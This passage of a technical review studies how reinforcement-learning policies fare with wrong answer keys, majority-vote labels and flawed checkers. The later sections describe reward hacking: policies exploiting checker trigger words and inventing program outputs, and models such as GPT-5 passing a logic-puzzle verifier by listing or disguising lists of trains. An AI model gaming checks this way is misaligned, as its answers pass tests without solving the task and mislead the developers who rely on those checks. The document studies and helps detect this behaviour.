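The keys discussed so far contain errors that researchers planted or selected. In *SwS*, Liang and colleagues tested a more natural case, where a model weaker than the policy supplied the answers.

The usual difficulty filter removed many of the wrong labels, because the policy rarely made the same mistakes as the weaker model. Developers who already filter by difficulty get this protection without an extra step.

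The filter works only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. Models with similar training data are likely to share more of their mistakes. The cleaned key in Zhu and Kang's experiment is the extreme case, because the labeller and the policy began as the same model, so the filter would remove little.

### How much of this rests on Qwen

Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. The main results in this section also come from Qwen models, including those on J and on active labels. Zhu and Kang ran all of their mathematics experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that responded strangely to coin flips.

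The size of a gain on MATH-500 is hard to interpret if the model had seen the questions. Comparing two keys on the same model is safer, since both runs start with the same memorised answers. Zhu and Kang also included the 2025 AIME and the 2024 AMC, which appeared after the model's last update. Contamination probably hides some of the harm from a wrong key, because a policy can give a memorised answer even when its reasoning has got worse.

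The amount of error a policy can tolerate is the result least likely to carry over to other models, since Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with fewer flipped questions than Qwen2.5-7B withstood. Shao and colleagues recommend testing any new reward on several model families, and the ICML version adds that researchers should also train with a worthless reward as a control. The reward for boxed answers was that control in the experiments on wrong labels. Without it, a policy that had only learned to format its answers properly could have been mistaken for one that had learned mathematics from a wrong key.

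## The policy's own majority vote as the answer key

Online Label Refinement uses the policy's most common answer to correct an existing answer key. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) has no existing key, so it treats the policy's most common answer to each question as the correct one. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed the method in *TTRL* for questions that come without answers, including those in the test they then use to evaluate the model.

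For each question, the policy generates 64 rollouts. A program extracts the final answer from each and uses the most common one as the label. The checker rewards every rollout whose answer matches the label, and GRPO updates the policy on 32 of the 64 rollouts. The policy votes again each time the question comes up, so the answer key changes as the policy does. The "majority" answer only needs more votes than any other answer, and often gets far fewer than half.

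The heuristic here is to label the policy's most common answer as correct. This works much better on easy questions than on hard ones. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the majority was wrong on about 26% of MATH-500 questions and 73% of the harder AIME 2024 questions. Because the label always comes from the policy's own answers, every wrong label is active, meaning that it rewards a wrong answer the policy actually gave.

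### Wrong labels and right rewards

When Zuo and colleagues began training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, only 37% of the labels were right, but 92% of the rewards matched those a correct answer key would have given. They call the reason a "lucky hit". A wrong answer correctly earns 0 whenever it differs from the label, even if the label is also wrong.

The right answer to the apple question is 15. Suppose three of ten rollouts end in 12, two end in 15, and the other five end in five different wrong numbers. The label is 12, the most common answer. The checker wrongly rewards the three 12s and wrongly gives the two 15s nothing, but it correctly gives the other five nothing. Half of the rewards are correct even though the label is wrong.

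On a mislabelled question, the only rollouts that get the wrong reward are those that match the label and those that give the right answer. Both groups were small on AIME 2024, where the most common answer initially had only 16.6% of the votes. Rewards on correctly labelled questions are all correct. Since 37% of the questions were correctly labelled and 92% of all rewards were correct, about 87% of the rewards on mislabelled questions were correct (0.37 + 0.63 × 0.87 ≈ 0.92).

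Zuo and colleagues conclude that these rewards are a reliable basis for training. They suggest that a weaker model may get more accurate rewards because its mistakes are more scattered. But the share of correct rewards is a poor guide to what the policy learns. If the label had been the post number 4127, eight of the ten rewards would have been correct and the policy would have learned nothing. With 12 as the label, each 12 gets an advantage of about +1.53 and every other answer gets −0.65. J for the question is 1 − 3/8 − 1 ≈ −0.38. The update makes the most common mistake, 12, more likely, and makes both the scattered mistakes and the right answer, 15, less likely.

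The table continues the example as the answers converge.

| Stage | Rollouts ending in 12 | Ending in 15 | Other wrong answers | Average reward | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.3 | 50% |
| Later | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 10% |
| End | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0% |

The reward rises throughout, even as the policy stops giving the right answer. At the end, every advantage is 0, so the question no longer affects the policy.

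*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proves that a policy trained on its own majority vote ends up always giving its initial majority answer, as long as that answer remains the majority answer throughout training. In the paper's analysis, a KL penalty of strength β limits each round of training. If a round ran to completion, it would multiply the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, an answer that starts with 30% of the votes would have 54% after one round, 76% after two and 90% after three. Real updates move in the same direction but go only part of the way each time.

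If training on other questions makes 15 more common than 12 before the answers converge, the label changes to 15 and the same process then favours the right answer.

### The gain on AIME 2024

TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, but the model's accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 4.6% to 10.0% on AIME 2024.

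A policy that merely converged on its initial majority answers would be exactly as accurate as those answers. He and colleagues found that TTRL did better. Before training, the majority of 1,024 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 50.8% of questions. After training, a single answer was right 68.1% of the time. (They say the benchmark is AIME 2024, but the scores after training are identical to those that Zuo and colleagues report for AMC.) Training must therefore have replaced some wrong majorities with right ones.

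Some of the improvement probably has little to do with mathematics. Zuo and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500. Before training, it got 25.9% of the easiest questions right, compared with 32.5% on the second-hardest level, so it was probably rambling or failing to present its answers properly. Many rewards can correct that, including Shao and colleagues' reward for any boxed answer. After training, the average length of its answers to the easiest questions fell from 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072, to 624, and its accuracy rose to 71.2%. TTRL added 17 points on the hardest level, where format matters less, compared with 45 on the easiest.

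*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) provides better evidence that wrong majorities can be harmless early in training. The majority was right on only about a third of the training questions, yet training on its answers recovered most of the gain from correct labels. It also corrected some wrong majorities on held-out questions. A run rewarded for correct answers came to agree with the majority almost as often as the run rewarded for agreeing, so the two rewards push the policy in much the same direction at first. However, the corrections on held-out questions came after only 20 training steps, and longer runs have gone badly.

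### Collapse on a full training set

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a collection of about 17,000 competition problems. At first, majority labels worked at least as well as correct ones on three benchmarks. Later, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi report that in one of these runs, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps. They also cite a run from another study in which rollout accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as the reward rose.

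He et al. varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of rollouts. Nearly every setting eventually failed. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

The policy collapsed sooner when more votes were used. With 32 rollouts per question it collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 it took 220, while runs with eight or fewer completed a full pass without collapsing. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error. More votes reduce the variation from sampling, so they identify the policy's most likely answer more reliably, but they do not help on questions where that answer is wrong. Without outside supervision, there is generally no way to identify those questions.

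A control experiment shows that the wrong labels cause the collapse. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained three Qwen3 models on majority labels, and the models improved briefly and then deteriorated. Training stayed stable when the researchers used the true answers to remove questions whose majority label was wrong.

The starting model also matters. In He and colleagues' experiments, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40. *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B got worse from the start with each of several rewards that need no labels.

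He and colleagues suggest using the time to collapse as a test of how much a model would gain from training on correct answers. The test ranked seven models well and used 5.6 times fewer tokens than training them all on correct answers. Measuring collapse requires a correct answer key, because they define it as the point where fewer than 1% of rewards are correct, yet they describe the test as needing no correct answers.

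### Losses hidden by the average

Average accuracy can also hide damage before any collapse. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked each question separately while training three models with TTRL on MATH-500 and AIME 2025. They report that the models lost 21.6% of the questions and newly learned 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed level or rose.

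The comparison exaggerates the imbalance. A question counts as lost if at least half of the policy's answers were right early in training and that share later fell by more than 20 points. It counts as learned only if the share rose from below 15% to at least 50%, so a question that improved from 20% to 100% doesn't count as learned.

One weak model also accounts for most of the losses. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct lost 53.8% of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost 13.8% and Qwen3-4B lost 0.8%. The Llama figure is hard to reconcile with the model's reported accuracy, which rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. On the lost questions, the share of right answers fell by an average of 63 points. Even with the best results the categories allow on every other question, the model's final accuracy could not exceed about 45%. The reported accuracy may come from an earlier checkpoint, but the exact number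 of losses is uncertain.

The way the losses happen is more convincing because it matches the apple example. Early in training, the samples are split between right and wrong answers, and the majority answer keeps changing. Then one answer becomes dominant. On MATH-500, right answers made up 41.1% of the Llama model's samples during the unstable period and 3.3% afterwards. Lin and colleagues call the share of questions whose majority answer changes from one step to the next the flip rate. The flip rate fell before accuracy did, so a developer can treat a drop in it as a warning without knowing any correct answers.

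### Why small sets of questions are safer

He and colleagues trained on random subsets of DAPO-17k with between 32 and 16,384 questions, always for 600 steps of 32 questions each. Runs with 32 or 128 questions stayed stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. When they repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, the runs with 32 questions never collapsed and those with 512 always did. Training on the 40 questions of AMC 2023, as in test-time training, also remained stable and improved accuracy on both AMC and AIME 2024.

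They think a policy can settle on answers to a few questions through small, local changes, while thousands of questions force it to change its general behaviour. After 600 steps, the policy trained on 512 questions had moved about twice as far from the starting model, measured by KL divergence, as the policy trained on 32.

Repetition probably contributes too. In 600 steps, the policy trains on each question 600 times if the set has 32 questions, but only about once if it has 16,384. With few questions, the votes soon become unanimous, so the advantages fall to zero and training stops changing the policy. A large set keeps supplying questions on which the policy's answers still differ.

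*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) compares two speeds. With N questions, each question settles on its own answer at a speed proportional to 1/N. A drift that affects all questions at once, such as a growing tendency to give the same answer to everything, grows at a speed that does not depend on N. With few questions, the answers settle before the drift becomes serious. Removing the shared part of the change eliminated the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. The paper also describes a protective effect in which what the policy learns on one question carries over to others, so adding data does not always cause collapse.

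Stability does not mean the labels are right. He and colleagues also selected 32 questions on which a wrong answer had more than 40% of the initial votes. After 100 steps, none of the majority labels was right, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved. Those gains can hardly have come from correct labels, and they resemble what Zhu and Kang saw with a wrong key, where the policy could still learn to format its answers.

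A test set is not always small enough to avoid collapse. MATH-500 has 500 questions, close to the size at which He and colleagues saw every run collapse, and Lin and colleagues found the heaviest losses on it.

### Remedies without outside checks

Lin and colleagues use the flip rate in their method, TTRL-Guard. The method reduces rewards while the majority answer is changing and gives small rewards to other answers with enough votes. If one answer then dominates, the method skips many of the updates on that question. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, TTRL-Guard cut the share of MATH-500 questions lost from 53.8% to 24.0%, and average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 24.1% with plain TTRL to 29.2%. For Qwen3-4B, average accuracy rose from 57.6% to 59.7%.

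Another option is a bonus for rare answers. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) finds that a fixed bonus can prevent collapse when added before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, but not when added afterwards. As the rollouts come to agree, the standard deviation shrinks, so the division magnifies the reward for agreeing. A bonus added after the division is presumably too small to offset this.

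With both methods, the policy keeps producing alternatives to the majority answer for longer. Neither method distinguishes correct alternatives from incorrect ones, so both preserve rare mistakes as much as rare correct answers.

### A proof for the majority answer

*JURY-RL* (2026) still uses the vote to pick a candidate answer, but the reward depends on a formal proof. The system translates the policy's most common answer into a formal statement and tries to prove it in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. If it succeeds, the rollouts with that answer receive the reward. If it does not, the system discards the majority answer and assigns a fallback reward that averages zero across the group, so that an unproved answer isn't rewarded just for being popular.

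According to Gupta and Joshi, this matched training on correct answers for three models. In one case, the average over nine benchmarks was 35.40 with the proofs and 35.56 with correct answers.

The method needs no human labels, and it checks only one candidate per vote, however many rollouts there are. But it needs a system that can translate mathematical statements into Lean and prove them, and about 15% of the answers that system approved were wrong. Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means the same as the original question.

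### Buying labels for a fifth of the questions

Wang, Lu and colleagues instead obtained correct answers for 20% of the questions in each batch, about 3,400 per pass through a set of 17,000. To choose these questions, they compared the rollouts' advantages under the majority label with their advantages under the correct one. The distance between the two lists of advantages is the corrective advantage gap.

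If the majority is right, the gap is 0 and the label is a waste of money. In the apple example, where 12 has three votes and the correct answer, 15, has two, the gap is about 5.2. A correct label there stops the policy from being rewarded for 12 and also rewards it for 15. If none of the ten rollouts had ended in 15, the label would only remove the reward for 12, and the gap would be about 3.2.

The gap can be computed only after buying the label, so the researchers' method, CARE, predicts it from the distribution of answers, their lengths and the model's internal activations. CARE first picks out the majority labels most likely to be right and trains the model on them. It then buys labels for the remaining questions with the largest predicted gaps and drops the rest. It also uses the labels it buys to train the predictors.

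The table shows average accuracy in per cent on six mathematics benchmarks. For the true-gap column, the researchers used the correct answers to choose the best labels to buy, but kept the majority labels for all other questions.

| Model | Before training | Majority labels only | 20% bought at random | 20% bought by true gap | CARE, 20% bought | All labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
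| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.9 | 23.2 | 22.9 | 22.8 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.7 | 32.0 | 32.2 | 35.0 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.4 | 36.5 | 35.5 | 39.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |

Labels bought at random made almost no difference. Choosing them well helped the two larger models, but for the smallest, even perfect selection did no better than random selection. CARE outperformed perfect selection on all three models, so much of its advantage must come from dropping doubtful majority labels. Other selection rules also worked better when the researchers trained only on the bought labels. A developer with a small labeling budget should therefore choose carefully which labels to buy and avoid relying on most of the majority votes.

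*Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) recommends buying labels for the questions the model is most uncertain about. But when Wang, Lu and colleagues chose the questions with the most widely spread votes, their results were close to those from choosing at random. Selecting by uncertainty misses questions where the policy consistently gives the same wrong answer.

With labels for 40% of the questions, CARE matched training on all the correct labels, though this was tested only on the smallest model.

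### Weighting votes with a tool

A third kind of check changes the vote itself. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an external tool checks the policy's answers, so that an answer that passes can win the vote over a more common wrong answer.

Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which only 25% to 39% of the answers a tool approved were right. Giving approved answers more weight in the vote still beat plain majority voting on all 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

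The apple example shows how this is possible. Suppose the tool approves both 15s, one of the 12s and three of the other wrong answers, so only a third of its approvals are right. If an approved answer counts as three votes, 15 gets six votes, 12 gets five and no other answer gets more than three, so the label is now right. The tool's mistakes do little harm because they are spread over several answers.

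This method needs no correct answers, but the tool has to check every rollout that votes, not just one candidate per question. In the same study, discarding every answer that the tool rejected made training worse. Suppose six of ten rollouts end in 15, but the tool approves only one rollout, which wrongly answers 9. With weighting, 15 still wins by six votes to three, but discarding the rejected answers makes 9 the label.

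## Checkers that apply a fixed rule: planted triggers and a logic puzzle

Under majority voting, false positives came from wrong labels. They can also occur when every stored answer is right, if the checker tests something slightly different from what the developer wants. A checker that applies a fixed rule makes systematic errors, which the policy can learn to trigger. In 2026, one team studied this by planting known errors in a checker for sums. Another found that models exploited a logic-puzzle checker that its designers had called perfect.

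### Errors planted in a checker for sums

Egashira and colleagues trained policies on long sums, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 = 79.637. The library that generates these sums, described in *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025), covers over 100 kinds of task and has a practically unlimited supply of questions. No policy saw the same sum twice, so it could not memorise answers.

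The two main models were Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B. Each trained for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and each step used four rollouts for each of 64 sums. The policy had to put its answer in a box. The researchers started from a faultless checker and changed one thing per run:

- Some checkers rejected right answers written in a certain way. One rejected any response that contained the code for a displayed formula, and another rejected any response in English.
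- Some accepted wrong answers that were close enough, within either 10% or 100% of the right one.
- Some accepted any response that contained a certain word, either "Certainly" or "python".
- For comparison, some made random errors, either rejecting a fixed share of right answers or accepting a fixed share of wrong ones.

The table gives the percentage of 500 new sums that each trained policy got right on a single attempt.

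| The checker's error during training | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepted half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejected half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejected right answers with a displayed formula | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepted answers within 10% | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepted answers within 100% | 66.9 | 50.8 |
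| Accepted anything with "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepted anything with "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Egashira and colleagues distinguish three bad outcomes. In a delay, the true reward rises more slowly but ends up about as high as with a faultless checker. In a plateau, it rises and then levels off too low. In a collapse, it eventually falls, often to almost nothing. Random errors mostly caused delays, as Rad and colleagues' theory predicts for a positive J. But training can end before the model catches up. OLMo, trained with a checker that rejected half of the model's right answers, was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps.

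Systematic false negatives, too, only delayed learning, even in an extreme case. The checker that rejected English responses began with a false-negative rate of nearly 100%. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repeated English words that made the language detector misidentify the language. Both could then earn rewards for right answers and began to improve. The policy loses nothing by avoiding a false negative if it can give the same answer in another form. If a checker rejected every answer to a certain kind of question, the policy could not avoid the false negatives this way and would learn nothing from those questions.

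Systematic false positives were much worse. When the checker accepted close answers, the false-positive rate reached nearly 100% by about step 50. From then on, almost every rollout earned the reward, and the policy stopped improving.

A policy that plateaus may still be able to do the task. Qwen trained with "Certainly" solved 90.0% of the sums at least once in 16 attempts, about the same as the 91.0% for the faultless checker, but it was inconsistent, solving 64.3% on a single attempt. That 64.3% is less of an improvement than it looks, because the researchers got the untrained Qwen model to 53.3% just by making its sampling less random. After training with "python", by contrast, Qwen solved only 4.0% of the sums in 16 attempts, down from 86.2% before training.

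### The behaviour that comes with a word

Surprisingly, one of the two words did much more damage than the other, though both are equally easy to add to an answer. The trained policies learned the whole way of answering in which "python" usually appears, although they could have earned the reward by putting the word at the top of a correct calculation.

For "Certainly", the policy started with "Certainly! Let's solve the arithmetic problem step by step" and then did the sum properly. For "python", it wrote a short program followed by an invented output. In one example, the program was a reasonable way to calculate 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, but the policy could not run it. It wrote −33.054 as the result and gave that as its boxed answer.

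The same word can affect another model differently. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave better answers when it wrote Python, so a checker that rewarded "python" might well have caused a plateau in that model instead of a collapse. The damage therefore depends on both which words fool the checker and what the policy does when it uses them.

### Conditional advantage

Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage of a trigger. They calculate each rollout's advantage from the true rewards, then take the average over the rollouts that contain the trigger *t*:

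C(t) = sum of the true advantages of rollouts containing t / number of rollouts containing t

Suppose there are eight rollouts for the same sum and four are correct. The true advantage is +1 for each correct rollout and −1 for each wrong one. Three rollouts begin with "Certainly", and two of these are correct, so C("Certainly") = (1 + 1 − 1)/3 ≈ +0.33. Two other rollouts contain "python", and both are wrong, so C("python") = −1.

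If the checker also accepts anything containing "python", it rewards the four correct rollouts and the two with "python". The mean reward is 0.75, and each rewarded rollout gets an advantage of about +0.58. The update now makes the "python" rollouts more likely instead of less likely. If the checker accepts "Certainly" instead, it rewards five rollouts, each with an advantage of about +0.77. The average advantage of the "Certainly" rollouts rises from +0.33 to +0.77, so the error strengthens a habit that training would have encouraged anyway.

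In the first case, the policy is still rewarded for correct arithmetic. But at the start, Qwen gets only about one sum in five right, while a response with "python" earns the reward every time. Writing made-up programs earns reward more reliably than doing the arithmetic, so it becomes more common. Once every response contains "python", all the advantages are zero, so training doesn't correct the made-up results.

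A trigger also has to appear in a response before it can be rewarded. To test how much the starting frequency matters, the researchers sampled 10,240 responses from the untrained OLMo model and picked three-token phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They trained a separate policy for each of about 60 phrases, with a checker that accepted any response containing that phrase. The table shows four examples.

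| Phrase accepted by the checker | Conditional advantage | Starting frequency | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to cause a plateau, whether they were common or rare. They appear in good solutions, so they spread as the policy improves. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause a collapse if they were common at the start and to do little harm if they were rare. "Reason step by" comes from the instructions in the prompt, and the policy rewarded for using it ended up repeating the prompt over and over without answering.

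The researchers say that rare, harmful phrases disappear because the true reward does not reinforce them. That can't be the whole explanation, because the checker gives the maximum reward to any response with the phrase, so such a response never has a negative advantage. "Let me verify" probably became rarer because the policy was learning a more direct way to solve the sums, which didn't use the phrase. The outcome would then depend on whether the phrase or the direct method spreads first, which may be hard to predict for phrases of moderate frequency.

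The instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the planted error had no effect. But it did worse than the base models with "Certainly". The researchers think this is because it can give many correct answers without that opening, so the word is a weak sign of whether an answer is right.

The checker also has to reward the error often enough for the policies to exploit it. When "python" earned an undeserved reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely, and Qwen's accuracy began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, the policies did not exploit the error, and training went nearly as well as with a faultless checker. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but conditional advantage is based on the true rewards, so it does not depend on how often the checker rewards the error. A simpler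 explanation is that Qwen can learn to get about 86% of the sums right, which eventually earns more reward than a trick that works 50% or 80% of the time, but less than one that always works.

Conditional advantage helps to predict how much harm a flaw will do, while a related measure has predicted which flaw in a model judge a policy will find first. For each of 14 kinds of empty answer, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiplied how often the policy gave it before training by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where the policy exploited the judge, it started with the kind that had the highest product. They had taught the policy these answers beforehand because it almost never gave them on its own.

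A developer needs true rewards for a sample of the policy's responses to calculate conditional advantage; inspecting the checker is not enough. A few hundred questions with trusted answers may be sufficient (Egashira and colleagues used 640), but someone also has to guess which features of a response might be triggers.

### A narrower tolerance that did more harm

The checker that tolerated close answers allowed errors in both directions. For the sum above, a 10% tolerance accepts anything from about 71.67 to 87.60. Egashira and colleagues then halved this range so that the checker allowed errors in only one direction, either slightly too high or slightly too low. The one-sided checker makes strictly fewer mistakes, since it accepts nothing that the original rejects, but the policies trained with it were less accurate, and OLMo's true reward dropped the most.

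The researchers suggest that a one-sided range pushes the policy to overestimate or underestimate. If four rollouts answer 78, 79.637, 81 and 120, a checker that uses the full range rewards the first three equally, so the update favors answers near the right one on either side. A checker that uses only the upper half rewards just 79.637 and 81. This gives 81 an advantage of +1 and 78 an advantage of −1, although both are about equally wrong.

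A policy that makes small arithmetic mistakes can also get more reward by aiming too high. If it aims for the right answer, 79.637, a small error downwards loses the reward. The safest target is the middle of the accepted range, around 83.6. If the range were centered on the right answer, the safest target would be the right answer.

At the start of training, the one-sided checker has the lower false-positive rate and therefore the higher J. A developer who used either number to choose between the two checkers would pick the one-sided checker, which is the worse one.

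Checkers with a tolerance exist outside the laboratory. *Where the Verifier Fails* tested one that accepts a numerical answer within one part in 10,000 of the right one, so it counts 10,001 as equal to 10,000. The checker accepted every off-by-one answer when the right answer was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller. The test involved no training, so it doesn't show whether a policy would exploit the error. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments with the instruction-tuned model, a tolerance of one part in 10,000 caused a plateau, and all the larger tolerances they tried caused a collapse.

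### Occasional use of a faultless checker

Developers sometimes have a reliable checker that is too expensive to use all the time. To test whether using one occasionally would help, Egashira and colleagues switched between the faulty checker and the faultless one during training.

For errors that caused a plateau, using the faultless checker on one step in ten was enough to reduce the plateau to almost a delay. In a run of 500 steps, that means correct rewards for about 3,200 of the 32,000 sums. For "python", using the faultless checker on one step in ten only slowed the collapse, but using it on one step in two prevented it.

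In most cases, however, the false-positive rate still rose to 100%. The policy kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. Few correct rewards were enough because, once every response contains the trigger, the faulty checker gives every rollout the same reward, whether the answer is right or wrong, and its steps no longer change the policy. Only the steps with the faultless checker do, so the policy becomes accurate but still includes the trigger in every response.

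The main results held up with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a larger model, OLMo3-32B. But they all come from one simple task, and most involve one planted error at a time. Real checkers often have several flaws, which can interact. When the researchers combined the reward for "Certainly" with the rejection of English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, where "Certainly" was of no use, and its learning was only delayed, while OLMo collapsed completely.

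### A checker that tests only the labels

The second case involves an error that nobody planted. *SLR* (Helff, Omar and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 19,000 logic puzzles based on a problem from 1980. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars, for example by colour and length, and states which trains travel east and which travel west. The model has to find a rule that explains the directions and write it in Prolog, a logic programming language.

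The program that makes the puzzles chooses a hidden rule, generates trains at random and uses the rule to label each train's direction, so none of the labels can be wrong. The checker judges a model's rule by running it on the trains in the puzzle and testing whether it gives each one the right direction. Comparing the text of the two rules would not work, because the same rule can be written in many ways. The researchers described the puzzles as having "a perfect symbolic judge".

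The smallest puzzles have two trains. Suppose train0 has a red car and travels east, while train1 has a blue car and travels west. The intended kind of answer is

eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).

This means that a train travels east if it has a red car. But a model can also write

eastbound(train0).

This means only that train0 travels east. When the checker runs it, train0 comes out as eastbound. Nothing in the answer makes train1 eastbound, so Prolog treats it as not eastbound. Both labels are right, so the checker accepts the answer even though it contains no rule. With more trains, the model just has to write a longer list.

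In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found models doing this in two ways. In one puzzle, GPT-5 Mini listed the eastbound trains, from train0 to train9. In another, GPT-5 wrote a list disguised as a rule. It stated that a train travels east if it has car0_1 or any of the other cars it named, up to car10_1. Each car belongs to only one train, so naming the cars identifies the trains.

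The researchers see the disguised list as a sign that training may encourage models to hide what they are doing, but the model may simply have been trying to follow the benchmark's format instructions. These call for a rule of the form "eastbound(Train) :- Body", built from a given set of terms that includes has_car. Unlike a plain list of trains, a disguised list has this form.

### Renaming the trains

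The researchers detect both kinds of list with isomorphic perturbation testing. They give every train and car in the puzzle a new name, leave colours, lengths and other properties unchanged, and run the model's original answer on the renamed puzzle. An answer that passes on the original puzzle but fails on the renamed one counts as a shortcut.

In the example, train0 becomes t1, its red car becomes c1, train1 becomes t2 and its blue car becomes c2. The rule about red cars still works, because t1 has a red car and t2 does not. The list fails because it mentions only train0, a name that no longer appears, and so does not identify t1 as eastbound. The test needs only the model's final answer, so outsiders can use it on commercial models whose reasoning they cannot see.

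The test detects shortcuts only if they depend on names. A model could instead list full descriptions of the eastbound trains, saying that a train travels east if it has a short red car followed by a long blue one, or a long green car followed by a short white one, and so on. That list would still pass after the renaming. Passing therefore doesn't guarantee that a model has found a general rule, and the test's count of shortcuts is a minimum. Testing the answer on new trains labeled by the hidden rule would also detect lists of descriptions.

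### Which models took the shortcut

The researchers gave each model 1,000 puzzles, 250 at each of four difficulty levels. The table shows how many shortcuts were taken at each level by the models that took any, along with GPT-5 Mini at low effort. The last column gives the share of hard puzzles that each model solved with a rule that still worked after the renaming.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hard puzzles solved |
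|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | Low | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | Medium | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 23% |
| GPT-5 Mini | High | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Medium | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 | 3% |
| GPT-5 | Not stated | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | Not stated | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2% |

Of the 500 shortcuts, 459 were on medium or hard puzzles, so models mostly resorted to lists when the real rule was difficult to find. For GPT-5 Mini, more effort led to more shortcuts but also more real solutions, apparently because the extra reasoning helped it find any answer that would pass. However, nearly three quarters of all the shortcuts came from one small model, GPT-5 Nano.

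Helff and colleagues conclude that taking shortcuts is specific to models trained with RLVR. None of the models they classify as trained without it, such as GPT-4o and Ministral, took any. But OpenAI has not said exactly how it trained its models, so the classification is partly a guess. OLMo-3 7B and OLMo-3 32B, which certainly had RLVR training, took no shortcuts either. OLMo-3.1 32B, which had longer RLVR training than OLMo-3 32B, took 13. The two 32B models are otherwise similar, so this comparison is more useful, though 13 in 1,000 is not many.

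The research group has since tested many more models, and the results weaken both conclusions. On AIML-TUDA's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, reasoning models from several companies took no shortcuts, including Gemini 3 Flash, which solves almost as many puzzles as GPT-5. Every entry with more than 13 shortcuts is an OpenAI model. More effort also does not always mean more shortcuts. GPT-5 Nano took 70 at low effort, 368 at medium and 325 at high, while the open model GPT-OSS 120B took 4, 57 and 11. The cause is therefore probably something more specific than RLVR, such as the tasks and checkers a company uses in training.

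### Two training runs with different checkers

Helff and colleagues got more direct evidence by training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on the train puzzles for about 500 steps. The two runs differed only in the checker. One copy earned a reward if its answer gave the right labels on the original puzzle, and the other if its answer gave the right labels after the renaming. The researchers recorded both scores for both copies.

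For the copy trained on the original labels, the two scores rose together until about step 250. Then the score on the original puzzles kept rising, while the score on the renamed puzzles levelled off. By the end, the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. If each answer earned either 0 or 10, roughly 35% of its answers were shortcuts. For the copy trained on renamed puzzles, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

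Since the runs differed only in the checker, the experiment shows that checking only the labels can teach a model to list the trains. It does not show that OpenAI's models learned the habit the same way. The researchers report one run for each checker, with one fairly small model and one type of puzzle, so the timing and size of the gap could easily differ in other runs or with other models or puzzles.

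The result is a plateau in Egashira and colleagues' terms, but their findings on sums would not have predicted it. In the sums, triggers usually did little harm if they were rare at the start and their conditional advantage was not positive. A list of trains meets both conditions. It must have been rare at the start, because the two scores were the same for 250 steps, and its conditional advantage cannot be positive, because it never earns the true reward.

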